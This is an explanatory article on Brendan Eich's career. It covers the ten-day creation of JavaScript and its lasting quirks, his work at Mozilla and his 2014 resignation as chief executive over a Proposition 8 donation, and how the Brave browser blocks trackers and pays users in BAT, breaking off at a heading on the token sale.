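# Brendan Eich's career from JavaScript to Brave

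## How did Eich create JavaScript, and what did he build in ten days?

Brendan Eich is an American programmer and technology executive best known for creating JavaScript, the programming language that runs inside web pages. He wrote its first version in May 1995 at Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers. In 1998 he co-founded Mozilla, the open-source project that took over Netscape's browser code and later produced Firefox. He became chief technical officer of the Mozilla Corporation in 2005 and its chief executive in March 2014, but resigned after eleven days. Since 2015 he has run Brave Software, which he co-founded. Brave makes a browser that blocks advertisements and trackers (code that reports a visitor's activity to third parties). The company launched a cryptocurrency, the Basic Attention Token, in 2017 and has since moved into web search and AI assistants.

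A browser fetches pages from the web and displays them. The pages arrive as HTML, a markup language that labels each piece of text as a heading, a link, a form field and so on. HTML cannot add up a column of figures or check that a visitor has filled in a form. Those tasks need a program, usually written in a scripting language, which is a language for short pieces of code that direct a larger application somebody else has built. An accountant who automates a spreadsheet with a few lines of Visual Basic is scripting. In early 1995, web pages had no scripting language.

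### Why Netscape wanted a language that looked like Java

Eich is the main source for the story of how he created JavaScript. The fullest account is *JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020), a 189-page history he wrote with Allen Wirfs-Brock, a later editor of the JavaScript standard. They used documents from the period where they could find them, and otherwise relied on interviews and memory, including their own.

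Eich earned a master's degree at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 1985, then joined Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, where he worked on networking code and the core of the Unix operating system. In 1992 he moved to MicroUnity, a well-funded start-up designing video processors, which was trying to invent a chip-making process, the circuits and the software all at once. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Brendan Eich*, he recalled Jim Clark, the founder of Silicon Graphics and co-founder of Netscape, saying that ten gambles with one-in-ten odds have a one-in-ten-billion chance of all succeeding. At both companies Eich wrote small special-purpose languages for the programmers around him, so creating a new language in 1995 was less of a leap than the legend suggests.

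Former colleagues asked Eich to join Netscape in 1994, but he stayed at MicroUnity another year to finish work there. An invitation to "do Scheme in the browser" finally drew him to Netscape. Scheme is a small dialect of the old research language Lisp, and Eich knew it mostly from a famous textbook. When he started on April 3, 1995, he found that the plan had changed.

Netscape had turned down a low offer from Microsoft in late 1994, and its managers now expected Microsoft to compete with a browser of its own. They responded by allying with Sun Microsystems, which was promoting Java, a new language that was still unreleased. With Java in the browser, people could run serious programs there and would need Windows less. Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen's slogan for the plan was "Netscape plus Java kills Windows." The two companies announced their plan on May 23, 1995.

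That left little room for Scheme, or for any second language. Doubters dominated at Sun and were a majority at Netscape, and they asked why Java could not do the scripting. The reply was that Java in 1995 was far too difficult for beginners. Even a trivial program needed a `main` method inside a class inside a package, and the programmer had to declare a type for every variable. The case for having two languages drew on Microsoft's example. Microsoft already sold Visual C++ to professionals and Visual Basic to the designers, accountants and amateurs who combined the professionals' components. Andreessen and Bill Joy, a founder of Sun, wanted the same pairing for the web.

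Douglas Crockford, a well-known writer on JavaScript, later gave a different account, in which Eich talked his boss into creating a new language and ruling out the existing ones. In *Popularity*, Eich (2008) accused him of making up stories. Eich wrote that Netscape's managers had wanted a language in the browser before he arrived, and that upper engineering management ordered that it "look like Java", which ruled out Perl, Python and Tcl along with Scheme. Eich, unlike Crockford, was there, but he also concedes that his demo very quickly became a fait accompli.

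The last doubt was whether Netscape had anyone who could design a language in time for the test release due in September, and the demo answered it. Eich had spent April in the server group because the browser team had no vacancy, and he used the month to think about what the language should be. In May he moved to the browser team and started writing it.

### What the prototype contained

Eich built the language, code-named Mocha, on a Silicon Graphics workstation. A lexer that he wrote by hand split a line such as `alert(2 + 3)`, which pops up a box with the answer, into a name, brackets, numbers and a plus sign. A parser, with one routine for each kind of phrase in the grammar, worked out how these pieces fit together and produced bytecode as it went. Bytecode is a compact list of elementary instructions (fetch 2, fetch 3, add them), which a simple, slow interpreter carried out one at a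 time. Eich could have skipped the bytecode and run the parsed text directly, but the team behind LiveWire, a Netscape server product, was already counting on Mocha and wanted its programs to load fast.

Eich had to make the language look like Java, but he could decide most of the rest of the design himself. His biggest departure from Java was to have objects without classes. In both languages, an object combines data with the operations that work on it. A Java programmer must first write a class, which defines what every object of that kind contains. Eich left classes out because they would have taken too long and risked making Mocha a competitor to Java. A Mocha object is instead a collection of named properties, and a script can add a property by assigning a value to it. For example, `pt.x = 0` sets the property `x` of the object `pt` to 0, creating the property if it doesn't already exist.

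Eich took an idea from Self, a research language he admired. In Self, an object that lacks a property can borrow it from another object, its prototype. Eich built Mocha's object model around a single link of this kind, but he ran out of time to make the link available to programmers, who got it more than a year later.

The one part of Scheme that Eich managed to keep in Mocha was its treatment of functions as values, like numbers. A script can store a function in a variable, attach it to an object or pass it to another function. This suits a browser well because a page spends most of its time waiting. A script gives the browser a function, and the browser calls it when the visitor clicks. The events, with names like `onclick`, follow those in HyperCard, Apple's kit for building interactive stacks of cards.

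Eich also included `eval`, which runs a piece of text as a program. Andreessen and a few early engineers had talked about wanting it. Some uses of `eval` required a function to return its own source code as text, but a Windows 3.1 computer had too little usable memory to keep that text. So within the ten days, Eich also wrote a decompiler, which reconstructs the source from the bytecode.

He borrowed the rest from other languages. Most statements and operators come from C, whose curly brackets Java had also adopted. The keyword `this`, the value `null` and later the whole date library came from Java. The keyword `function` came from AWK, a Unix tool for processing text, as Eich confirms in *A Brief History of JavaScript*. The loop that runs through an object's properties also came from AWK. In 2008 Eich still thought of the result as a "quickie love-child of C and Self", and he was glad of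 what he had taken from Scheme and Self but regretted what he had taken from Java.

At the end of the ten days, Eich showed the language to Netscape's whole engineering staff. Typing `mocha:` into the address bar split the page in two, and code he typed into the lower half ran in the upper half.

### Ten days and then ten months

In the best-known version of the story, Eich says, "I wrote JavaScript in ten days." But Eich (2011) explained in *New JavaScript Engine Module Owner* that only the prototype of the engine (the part of a browser that runs scripts) took ten days in May, and that connecting it to the browser took the rest of the year. He believes the dates were May 6 to 15, but no known record confirms them. In 2014, a host of JavaScript Jabber's *The Origin of JavaScript with Brendan Eich* asked whether somebody had given him a hard limit of ten days. He said yes, but then described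 a looser pressure to work quickly and convince the doubters at both companies.

Outsiders give much the same account. According to The History of the Web, an independent site, Eich could begin only ten days before the Sun deal and had a prototype by the end of that time; the language came together over the following months. An independent newsletter writer, in *Was Javascript really made in 10 days?*, also accepts the ten days but says they produced only a minimal internal demo. Neither account does much to verify the number, since both rely heavily on Eich's posts and interviews. The better reason to believe him is that a roomful of engineers saw the demo, and Netscape and Sun went public with Java about a week after he says he finished.

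The months after the demo were arguably harder. Eich had to design the objects that let a script access the page, such as `document.forms[0]` for the page's first form. He also had to fit them into a browser that Netscape's programmers had written in a hurry, without planning for scripts. When a visitor left a page, the browser cleared everything on it from memory, even if a script still had a reference to one of its forms. This caused crashes and security holes, and on the podcast JavaScript Jabber Eich compared the work to juggling chainsaws.

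A stranger bug affected form fields in nested tables. The browser laid out a nested table several times to measure it, and each pass added another copy of any form field inside to the list available to scripts, though only the last copy was real. One contractor, who had a demo on Monday and expected to lose the job, could not get a field to respond until Eich told him to use the last one in the list.

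Netscape froze the list of features in August 1995, released the first public test version in September and shipped JavaScript 1.0 with Navigator 2.0 in March 1996. Eich did nearly all the work alone, though Ken Smith, who had come to Netscape from Borland, converted Java's date code for him, and a few browser programmers helped connect the language to the browser. Version 1.0 lacked many features that programmers now expect. It had no regular expressions (patterns for searching text), no `switch` statement and no way to catch an error and carry on. A function could not contain another function, and arrays did not keep track of their own length. JavaScript 1.1 added working arrays in August 1996, and Wirfs-Brock and Eich treat that release as the completion of the original design. Regular expressions, `switch` and functions inside functions came in JavaScript 1.2 in 1997, and a way to catch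 errors came later.

JavaScript had changed from the ten-day version by the time the public first saw it, but most of the engine in the August 1996 release was still the prototype from May 1995. Eich was the only full-time developer on it for most of that time. That autumn, while managers were pressing him for a written specification, he stayed home for two weeks and rewrote the core from scratch, partly, he says, as a small strike against a company that was still understaffing the project. A colleague named the new engine SpiderMonkey, and Firefox's engine still had that name in 2020.

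### Two faults that stayed

The first example needs only a typing slip.

```
function addFees(price) {
  var total = price + 20;
  totl = total + 5;      // slip: should be "total"
  return total;
}
alert(addFees(100));     // displays 120, not 125
alert(totl);             // displays 125
```

The word `var` declares a variable that exists only inside the function. Nobody declared `totl`, and a stricter language would report an error. JavaScript instead creates a global variable, which every script on the page can access, and sets it to 125. The function returns the wrong number and no error appears. Wirfs-Brock and Eich call this a significant source of errors.

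*Coders at Work* (Pendleton, 2009) quotes an interview in which Eich blamed the rush for the trouble with global names. To avoid writing another object, he made the browser window also hold all global variables, a decision he called regrettable. Because other scripts and the browser can add names to the window, nobody can tell from the code alone whether an undeclared name is a mistake.

The second fault involves `null`, which programmers use to mean "no object", and `typeof`, an operator that gives a value's type.

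```
var user = null;
alert(typeof user);      // displays "object"
if (typeof user == "object") {
  alert(user.name);      // fails: null has no properties
}
```

The test in the third line should stop `null` but lets it through. Ellis (2018), in *typeof null*, traced the cause to the engine's early C code. The engine stores each value as 32 bits, and the last three are a tag for its type: 001 for a whole number, 100 for text, 000 for an object. `null` is stored as 32 zeros, so its tag is 000 and `typeof` returns "object". That code is from the 1996 rewrite, but Eich has said that the original Mocha had the same bug, and he remembers the same cause, that `null` shared its internal tag with objects.

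Accounts differ on whether Java is to blame for the `typeof null` error. The newsletter writer blames Java because `null` is in the language for Java's sake. That explains why the value exists, but not why `typeof` gives the wrong answer for it, since Java has no `typeof` to imitate. Eich's account, that the error exposes a shortcut in the engine, fits the code better. It is also hard to blame the ten days alone, because `typeof` only arrived with JavaScript 1.1, and one extra check would have fixed the error then. According to web.dev, a reference site for web developers, the error remains on purpose because correcting it would break existing pages.

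Other faults are easier to trace. The date library was a direct copy of Java's, including its bugs, so January is month 0 and the year 2000 caused trouble. Java is also the reason the language separates a plain piece of text from a String object, an influence Eich considers unfortunate. In his haste, he left out a garbage collector, the part of an engine that finds and frees memory a program no longer needs. Mocha used a cruder scheme until the rewrite. The newsletter writer thinks most of JavaScript's flaws have little to do with the deadline and calls this omission the one clear harm from the sprint. That seems to understate the harm, given what Eich says about the global object.

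Some of the worst trouble came from granting users' requests. Netscape staff who tried early versions wanted the text `"404"` to equal the number 404, so that they could compare error codes without converting them. Eich made the change after the ten days were over. As a result, `==` converts its operands, so `1 == '1'` and `1 == '1.0'` are both true, while `'1' == '1.0'` is false. He removed most of the conversions in JavaScript 1.2, in 1997, but then had to restore them.

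### Three names, a copy and a standard

Andreessen named the language Mocha. Netscape dropped that name because it feared a trademark dispute, and called the September 1995 test version LiveScript, which Eich thought lame. On December 4, 1995, Netscape and Sun jointly announced JavaScript. Sun owned the trademark and licensed it to Netscape. The press release presented the language as a complement to Java, for scripts that would adjust Java objects. The similarities between the two languages are mostly superficial, and the name has confused people for three decades.

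Microsoft was already working on a copy. Robert Welland joined its Internet Explorer team in October 1995 with instructions to put Visual Basic into the browser. The Visual Basic team told him that would take two years. He tried an existing variant, found it too complicated to connect to web pages, and began experimenting with an interpreter for the language he saw in Netscape's test releases. Internet Explorer 3 shipped in 1996 with both a cut-down Visual Basic and JScript, Microsoft's version of JavaScript. Netscape had published no proper specification, so Welland's colleague Shon Katzenberger ran trial versions against thousands of websites and worked backwards from every difference.

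This episode bears on Eich's usual defence of the rush, which is that he had to finish in ten days "or something worse than JS would have happened". Willison's *4 items tagged “brendaneich”* quotes the remark, which Eich wrote in 2010. His worry had some basis, since Microsoft announced in the same week as JavaScript that it meant to make Visual Basic a standard for web applications. But Microsoft was nowhere near ready in May 1995. The more immediate danger was probably the doubters at Sun and Netscape, who would have been content to ship Java alone.

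Pages that worked in one browser failed in the other because two versions of the language were in circulation. Netscape needed a standard that Microsoft would help to write but could not take over. The World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body, was not interested in adding this kind of programming language, so Carl Cargill, Netscape's standards expert, went to Ecma International, a Swiss-based body known for working quickly. Thirty people came to the first meeting, at Netscape's offices on November 21 and 22, 1996. Welland thought his own company's draft was inadequate and Netscape's was no better, so he stalled for a day and stayed up all night writing a new one with a friend. The committee chose it as the base text because it was a Word file and Ecma's editors used Word.

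Much of the standard records what the two engines already did. Guy Steele, the editor and a co-inventor of Scheme, would ask about an odd case. If Eich and Katzenberger were unsure or disagreed, each ran a test on his own engine. When the results matched, that behavior became the rule, and otherwise they argued it out. Eich hoped to include his repaired `==` in the standard, but Katzenberger successfully objected that it would break too many existing pages.

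Ecma approved the first edition in June 1997 and published it in September. Sun would not license the name JavaScript for the standard and Netscape would not give up LiveScript, so the committee kept its placeholder, ECMAScript, which Eich has said "sounds like a skin disease". Late in 1997 he passed the language to another Netscape engineer, Waldemar Horwat, and went to help found Mozilla. A second edition, mostly corrections, followed in August 1998. Horwat did much of the work on the third, which came out in December 1999 and ran to 172 pages, compared with 95 for the first. A fourth was fought over for years and never published.

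## What did Eich do at Mozilla, and why did he resign as chief executive after eleven days?

By the end of 1997 Netscape was losing the browser market to Microsoft, which gave Internet Explorer away. On January 23, 1998, Netscape announced that its own browser would be free too, and that it would publish the source code so that anybody could read it, change it and send improvements back. The job of sorting through those improvements went to a small group of Netscape employees that included Eich and the programmer Jamie Zawinski, who registered the address mozilla.org on January 24. The Mozilla project formally began on March 31. Its name, an old code name for Netscape's browser, combines "Godzilla" and "Mosaic", the browser Andreessen had worked on as a student.

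Eich was Mozilla's chief architect, with the main say over how its software fitted together. The project was at first meant only to supply code that companies such as Netscape would turn into products, a plan that depended on a sponsor. AOL bought Netscape in 1999 and shut down its browser division in July 2003. Eich and Mitchell Baker, who managed the project, then set up the non-profit Mozilla Foundation to continue the project without AOL.

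Dave Hyatt, Joe Hewitt and Blake Ross, not Eich, came up with Firefox, the browser that made Mozilla famous. Mozilla's main product at the time was a suite that bundled a browser with email and other tools. The three thought it was bloated and began an experimental version with only the browser. They called it Phoenix, then Firebird, and settled on Firefox in February 2004 after both earlier names had conflicted with names already in use. Version 1.0 came out that November. In August 2005 the Mozilla Foundation created a taxable subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, to make the browser, and Eich became its chief technical officer.

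Firefox was free, and most of Mozilla's money came from Google, which paid to be the browser's default search engine. Mozilla took in $123 million in 2010 and $163 million in 2011, about 85% of it from the Google contract. By then Google had been making a rival browser, Chrome, for three years.

Firefox had about 30% of the browser market around 2010, 10 or 11% in late 2015, about 4% in 2020 and roughly 3.3% in July 2026. These figures come from different counts, so they reliably show only that the share fell. Much of the fall happened while Eich was in charge of the technology, though the spread of smartphones probably contributed more than any engineering decision. Apple did not allow Gecko, Mozilla's browser engine, on the iPhone. Mozilla responded with Firefox OS, a phone system whose apps ran on web technology, and in early 2014 it announced a $25 handset for poorer countries. In *The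 Next Mission*, his farewell post of April 2014, Eich called Firefox OS more daunting and more important than Firefox, but Mozilla later cancelled it.

### SpiderMonkey and the fourth edition

Mozilla inherited SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine Eich had rewritten in 1996, with the rest of Netscape's source code. Eich remained its "module owner", the person responsible for a part of the code and the changes made to it, until he handed the role to Dave Mandelin in 2011.

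He also went back to arguing about the language itself. With Netscape in decline and Eich busy elsewhere, no one person or company could decide what JavaScript should become, so the Ecma committee had to. According to Wirfs-Brock and Eich, the committee spent nearly ten years on two largely separate attempts at a fourth edition of ECMAScript and finished neither.

The second effort split the committee. Eich's side, centered on Mozilla and Adobe, wanted a language fit for large programs. Their draft added classes, optional type declarations that let software check for mistakes, and packages and namespaces, which keep names in one part of a program from conflicting with names in another. Adobe already sold something similar, the language inside its Flash player. Microsoft and Crockford's employer, Yahoo, wanted to repair the third edition and document what browsers already agreed on. They thought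 the draft was too big, amounted to a new language, and risked breaking existing pages.

Eich's side could not win by holding out, because Internet Explorer still had most of the market in 2008 and web developers could not have used a standard that Microsoft declined to implement. That summer the committee gave up the fourth edition, and in August Eich announced a settlement under the name Harmony. Everyone would finish the small revision first, then work together on a larger one that was more modest than the abandoned draft. The committee permanently dropped packages, namespaces and early binding, which fixes what a name refers to before the program runs. It kept classes, but only as a more convenient way to write what functions and prototypes could already do.

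The small revision appeared in December 2009 as the fifth edition, with 245 pages. It added a strict mode, which a programmer switches on with one line and in which a slip like `totl` in the earlier example causes an error. Harmony became the code name for the sixth edition, which took until June 2015, ran to 545 pages and added classes. Eich lost the fight over the fourth edition, but seven years later, after he had left Mozilla, he got a fair part of what he had wanted.

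### March 24 to April 3, 2014

Mozilla had been without a permanent chief executive since Gary Kovacs stepped down in 2013. On March 24, 2014, the board gave Eich the job. In his post about the appointment, Eich recalled that he had been "acting manager" of the mozilla.org staff before Baker took over.

The trouble came from a $1,000 donation he had made in October 2008, when he was chief technical officer. The money went to the campaign for Proposition 8, a ballot measure that amended California's constitution to ban same-sex marriage. Voters passed it, but a court later struck it down. The ban ended in 2013, when the US Supreme Court left that ruling in place, according to MPR News' *Mozilla CEO resigns after furor over gay rights* (2014).

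Mozilla's leaders could not claim that the donation surprised them, because people had found Eich's name in a Los Angeles Times database of donors in March 2012 and passed the link around. Tim Chevalier (2014), who had just started at Mozilla as an engineer, recalls in *Killing the Messenger at Mozilla* that almost everybody there dismissed it as a personal matter. Eich wrote at the time that charges of hatred and bigotry were "false and unjust".

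The reception was different once Eich was chief executive. The first articles about the donation appeared on March 25. Hampton and Michael Catlin, a married couple who ran the small app company Rarebit, pulled their app from Mozilla's store. They said in a statement, quoted in EDGE Media Network's *Mozilla CEO Responds to Prop 8 Controversy*, that they could not support a foundation that promoted "someone with hateful views".

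Eich (2014) responded on March 26 in *Inclusiveness at Mozilla*, promising equality in employment and at events, no retreat on health benefits, and a new project to bring excluded people into open-source work. He asked for time to "show, not tell" and expressed "sorrow at having caused pain". Brodkin (2014), in *New Mozilla CEO issues statement, expresses “sorrow for causing pain”*, noted that Eich had not directly mentioned the $1,000, or the $2,100 he had given to Thomas McClintock, a California congressman who supported the ban.

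The next day, reporters picked up on Mozilla employees who were using Twitter to ask Eich to step down. According to Mozilla's *FAQ on CEO Resignation* (2014), there were fewer than ten of them and none reported to him directly. It also says that most staff who spoke up either backed him or disliked the donation but thought he would lead well. This is the employer's own account, published afterward, but it fits with what Christie Koehler, a queer developer at Mozilla, wrote at the time. According to Opus' *The Disappearance of Mozilla's CEO*, she was disappointed by the donation but had never suffered any hardship at work because of it.

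The pressure from outside Mozilla was much greater. On March 29 Baker stated that Mozilla supported marriage equality. On March 30 CREDO, a mobile phone company that funds progressive causes, launched a petition for Eich's resignation, which gathered more than 50,000 signatures. On March 31 the dating site OkCupid began greeting Firefox users with a message about him. OkCupid wrote that people who wanted to deny love to others "are our enemies, and we wish them nothing but failure". KQED reproduced the message, which urged visitors to use another browser but included a link for those who wanted to keep using Firefox.

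Eich gave several interviews on April 1. He told CNET he was sorry for the pain he had seen in the eyes of gay friends in 2012. Asked whether he would make the same donation again, he said, "I don't want to answer hypotheticals." According to The Advocate (2014), when asked whether he still opposed same-sex marriage, he answered, "I prefer not to talk about my beliefs." His reason was that people at Mozilla disagreed about many things and kept those disagreements out of their work. Autostraddle's *Mozilla CEO Brenden Eich Resigns Over Prop 8 Controversy* quotes him telling the Guardian that without this habit Firefox would not have existed, because he or somebody else would have been shut out. He added that Mozilla also had to work in countries such as Indonesia, where opinion on same-sex marriage was different.

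That same day he told Baker by phone that he was going to resign. He told senior managers on April 2, and Mozilla announced it on April 3. "Under the present circumstances, I cannot be an effective leader," he said.

*The Last Two Weeks*, Baker's (2014) memo to Mozilla's contributors, gives the fullest inside account. She and Eich had agreed that, whatever else they did, he must be free to stay true to his beliefs. They also knew that only he could calm things down, and their advisers doubted that calling his views private would end the controversy. They never found anything he could say that was both honest and useful. Meanwhile, some employees spent whole days answering angry messages, and there were death threats.

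### Did Mozilla push him out?

Three of Mozilla's six directors, Kovacs, John Lilly and Ellen Siminoff, left just before Eich's appointment, and the Wall Street Journal reported that all three had disagreed with the choice. The Register's *Mozilla DENIES reported claims of board rift over new chief Eich* (2014) relays the Journal's account, in which the directors thought Eich lacked the skills for the job. That objection had nothing to do with Proposition 8, though the departures are often wrongly described as a protest over it.

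Mozilla replied that two of the three had already planned to leave, one of them at the end of the search "regardless of the person selected", according to MacSurfer's *Objecting to new CEO, resignations sweep Mozilla board*. CNET later reported that only Lilly left because of the appointment. Lilly told the New York Times, "I left rather than appoint him," and would not explain further. Mozilla maintains that Eich's personal beliefs were not Lilly's reason for leaving. These accounts can all be true. Of the three directors, only Lilly left over Eich, probably because of doubts about him as a manager.

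Mozilla's account contradicts the second claim, that it fired him. Mozilla said that the board never asked him to resign and that, after he did, it invited him to stay in another senior post, which he declined. An unflattering detail in Baker's memo makes the offer easier to believe. She kept looking for a role for him until he became frustrated with her, because he thought only a complete break would settle the matter.

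Eich posted an announcement that he had resigned and was leaving to rest and travel with his family, but some people believed he had been fired. The web developer Laurie Voss, in *On Brendan Eich, equality, and freedom*, took the supposed lack of an announcement from Eich as a sign of a firing. Mozilla added to the misunderstanding when it announced the resignation with an apology for not having "stayed true to ourselves", which some people read as regret that he had not left sooner. Baker later explained that she had meant the long silence between the first blog posts and the interviews.

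Eich resigned under pressure, most of which came from outside the company. His departure set off a second protest, this time from people who objected to his leaving. Tens of thousands of people left negative comments on Firefox's feedback page, according to Catholic News Agency's *Amid backlash after resignation, Mozilla says it respects diverse views*.

### The argument over the donation

Chevalier regards Eich's donation as a public act and rejects the phrase "private beliefs", because the money went to a campaign to take a right away from people, some of whom worked for Mozilla. He also had a personal reason to object. When Chevalier was an intern, Eich had told him he would get the permanent job he wanted if Eich had any say in it. In Chevalier's view, Eich had also helped pay for television commercials that portrayed gay people as a danger to children. He concludes that nobody can lead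 a diverse organization after openly working against part of it. He also thinks Mozilla forgave the inventor of JavaScript for something it would not have accepted from a 17-year-old newcomer.

Voss criticized Eich less harshly and the board more. Everybody Voss had spoken to found Eich kind, and Voss could "just about" live with him as chief technical officer. But a chief executive is the public face of the organization, and the directors had known about the donation for two years. Voss admitted to having no consistent principle on the matter. If conservatives had driven out a chief executive for liberal views, Voss would have been outraged, but in this case "mob rule is fine with me", because Eich was wrong. That argument gives people who don't already agree with the critics little reason to change their minds.

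Marco Arment, a programmer and podcaster, made a better argument in *Political Views* (2014). He wrote that free speech entitles Eich to express any opinion but does not spare him the consequences, and that it equally entitles other people to call for a boycott. He then asked readers to suppose Eich had funded a ban on marriage for black people. Hardly anyone would object to a public demand for his removal in that case, so anyone who defends Eich has to explain why a ban on same-sex marriage was different.

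Andrew Sullivan, a gay writer who had argued for same-sex marriage since long before it was popular, tried to answer the comparison. In *The Freedom To Marry And The Freedom To Dissent* and the posts around it, he conceded nearly every opposing point: Eich had resigned, a chief executive is not an ordinary employee, and the boycotters were within their rights. But he argued that opinion had changed very fast. A large part of the country had opposed same-sex marriage in 2008 but now supported it, and he found it absurd to say that all those people had been bigots until they changed their minds. They had been persuaded, and he thought punishing the remaining opponents would only harden their views.

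Sullivan also cited section 1102 of California's labor code, which forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activity by threatening to fire them. He admitted that nobody had broken the law but thought the affair went against its spirit. This is the weaker part of his case, because the law restrains employers and, by Baker's account, Eich's employer tried to keep him. Those who wanted him gone were mostly users and other companies, engaging in lawful political activity of their own.

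About sixty supporters of same-sex marriage signed a joint statement making an argument similar to Sullivan's, which the Star Tribune published as *Persuade, don't punish gay rights opponents* (2014). The signers included Sullivan, the writer Jonathan Rauch and the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm Founders Fund later invested in Brave. They wrote that there was no evidence Eich had discriminated against anybody at Mozilla, and Chevalier's essay does not accuse him of that either. They also recalled Franklin Kameny, whom the US government fired in 1957 for being gay, partly on the ground that keeping him might reduce public confidence in it. The comparison is obviously imperfect, because Kameny had done nothing to limit anybody else's rights. But the reasoning in the two cases is uncomfortably similar, and critics who say that Eich became bad for business have to accept that employers once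 said the same about gay staff.

EDGE Media Network had reported that the Catlins, who started the boycott, would end it only if Eich was dismissed or changed his view. After he resigned, the Catlins wrote that they had wanted much less. Hampton Catlin had met Eich and asked him, without asking him to change his beliefs, to apologize for the discrimination that couples like them had faced under the law, which had caused the Catlins trouble with immigration. The couple had assumed Eich would agree and "go on to be a great CEO", and they took no pleasure in his resignation.

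Eich did not mention the controversy in his farewell post, which he devoted mostly to a talk he had just given at a Harvard privacy seminar about how large networks capture their users' data. He asked whether a browser could "unionize its users" so that they could bargain with the companies that profit from them. He thought it could, but did not know who would do the work. The following year he co-founded Brave to try it himself.

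## How do the Brave browser and its token work, and have they changed how the web is paid for?

Most websites are free to read because advertisers pay for them. Most web advertising is sold through other companies rather than directly by the sites. When somebody opens a news page, code from those companies loads too, recognizes the browser from its visits to other sites and helps to sell the ad space to the advertiser willing to pay most to reach that person. In O'Reilly's 2018 interview *The web is broken; let's fix it*, Eich called this "surveillance capitalism", a system in which advertisers and publishers can't find each other without third parties that track people.

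He had made this argument in January 2016, in Brave's *How to Fix the Web*. He wrote that the web needs advertising because most people can't or won't pay for every site they read. But advertising brings tracking, which drives people to use ad blockers, and if enough people block ads, sites lose their income. Eich treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which you depend on somebody whose interests differ from yours. A browser is supposed to act as its user's agent, yet ordinary browsers let almost any company with code on the page collect data on the user's habits. He proposed a browser that would block all of this, sell its own ads without tracking anybody, and share the money.

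### From Gecko to Chromium

Eich co-founded Brave with Brian Bondy, a programmer who had worked on Firefox for Windows. In *The road to Brave 1.0*, a 2019 post on Brave's site, Bondy says Eich contacted him in August 2014, four months after leaving Mozilla. Eich needed a Windows contractor, and Bondy was on a spreadsheet of talented programmers that Eich kept. By the time they had worked out what to build, Bondy had become a co-founder. They started in May 2015. That November, Brave (2015) announced $2.5 million in seed money from private investors, and by August 2016 the total had reached $7 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2016).

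The first version used Mozilla's Gecko engine. It could already find the advertising spaces on a page, and since Brave had no advertisements to put in them, it filled them with pictures of bearded men. The team gave up on it in December 2015, after 637 code changes, because basic parts such as menus were still months away. They switched to Electron, a kit for building desktop programs that contains Google's open-source Chromium engine. On January 20, 2016, they released version 0.7, which didn't have bookmarks yet.

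Electron got Brave to market but was a bad foundation for a browser. Each new version of Chromium took two developers six weeks of full-time work, and things broke every time. In late 2018 Brave moved its desktop browser directly onto Chromium, and Bondy says far more users stayed after that. After sixteen years at Mozilla, Eich now relies on an engine that Google mostly writes, except on iPhones, where Brave uses Apple's WebKit. Using Google's engine was probably the only choice Brave could afford. In his 2016 post, Eich described browser code as a billion-dollar investment that anybody could now use for free, and Brave had $2.5 million.

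### What Brave blocks

A web page is mostly a set of instructions to fetch other files, many of which come from companies other than the site's owner. Before Brave fetches a file, it checks the address against long lists of known advertising and tracking addresses, which volunteers largely maintain. If the address matches, Brave doesn't fetch the file, so the tracker's code never runs and the page loads faster.

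Brave calls this feature Shields and turns it on by default. Brave says Shields also blocks fingerprinting and cross-site cookies, the small files that let a company recognize the same browser on different websites. Fingerprinting scripts identify a browser without cookies, using details such as its screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. Brave slightly randomizes some of those details so that a browser doesn't look the same everywhere. The company keeps adding to the defaults. Brave (2026) announced in November that its desktop browser now removes a hidden identifier that Meta puts in Instagram and Facebook photos, which makes it harder to link copies of a photo across accounts and sites.

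Douglas Leith, a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin, compared the data that several browsers send to their makers and found that Brave sent the least identifying information. This supports Brave's claims about its own data collection, but it doesn't show how well Shields stop other companies from collecting data.

According to MediaPost's *Brave's New World*, Shields leave search ads alone because they respond to what a person has just typed and don't need a profile. Brave itself now mainly sells search ads.

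### From the advertiser to the user to the publisher

Brave started showing its own advertisements in April 2019. They were notifications of 60 to 70 characters that popped up outside the web page, and only people who had joined the Brave Rewards program received them, as AdExchanger reported at the time in *Brave Launches Ad And Rewards Platform, Pitting The Browser Against Ad Tech*.

An ordinary advertising network gathers people's browsing histories on its servers and picks advertisements there. Brave instead sends participating browsers a catalogue of current advertisements, and each browser picks from it based on the user's history, which never has to leave the device. Sacra's *Brave Sacrifices Ad Revenue for Privacy*, which relies on Brave's privacy policy, adds that Brave receives only an anonymized confirmation that somebody saw the advertisement.

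The confirmation has to be trustworthy, or people could invent views and collect money for them. Brave uses cryptographic tokens that work somewhat like casino chips, in that the cashier can tell a chip is genuine but not who first received it. In its terms of service for users, Brave says it learns approximately how much each person has earned but not which advertisements they saw. It also acknowledges there that, as a result, nobody, including Brave, can check with certainty that a particular user received the right share of the money for the advertisements shown to them.

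Brave's newer ad formats don't use browsing history, even on the device. Full-page ads on new tabs are targeted only by the user's country, and search ads only by country and query, according to an interview with Brave's advertising chief, Jean-Paul Schmetz, that PPC Land summarized in 2026.

Brave pays people in the Basic Attention Token (BAT). Suppose a shoe company pays $10 per thousand notifications, or one cent each, and one user sees 300 of them in a month.

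1. The shoe company owes Brave $3.00, which it pays in dollars.
2. The user's share is 70%, according to Brave's *Transparency Data Feed*, so the user is due $2.10 and Brave keeps $0.90.
3. Brave spends the $2.10 on BAT at a cryptocurrency exchange. If a token costs ten cents, that buys 21 BAT.
4. About once a month, Brave sends the tokens to the user's account at an exchange or to a wallet that the user controls.
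5. The user can hold the tokens, sell them, or give them to a website or video maker that has registered with Brave. If the user gives all 21 to a local newspaper, Brave may take a fee of up to 5%, and the newspaper gets about 20 BAT, worth $2.00.

In that case two-thirds of the shoe company's money reaches the newspaper, but only because the user chose to donate the tokens. If the user keeps them, the newspaper gets nothing, and Brave has also blocked the advertisements that would have paid it.

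Brave also doesn't guarantee the 70% share. Under its terms, it only has to give users at least as large a share as it keeps, which in this example could mean $1.50. That commitment covers only ads in the browser's own interface and in system notifications, not ads on web pages, including Brave's own pages and search results. A user who hasn't connected an account earns nothing, and Brave keeps the full $3.00. iPhone users can't earn anything because of Apple's rules.

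### The token sale

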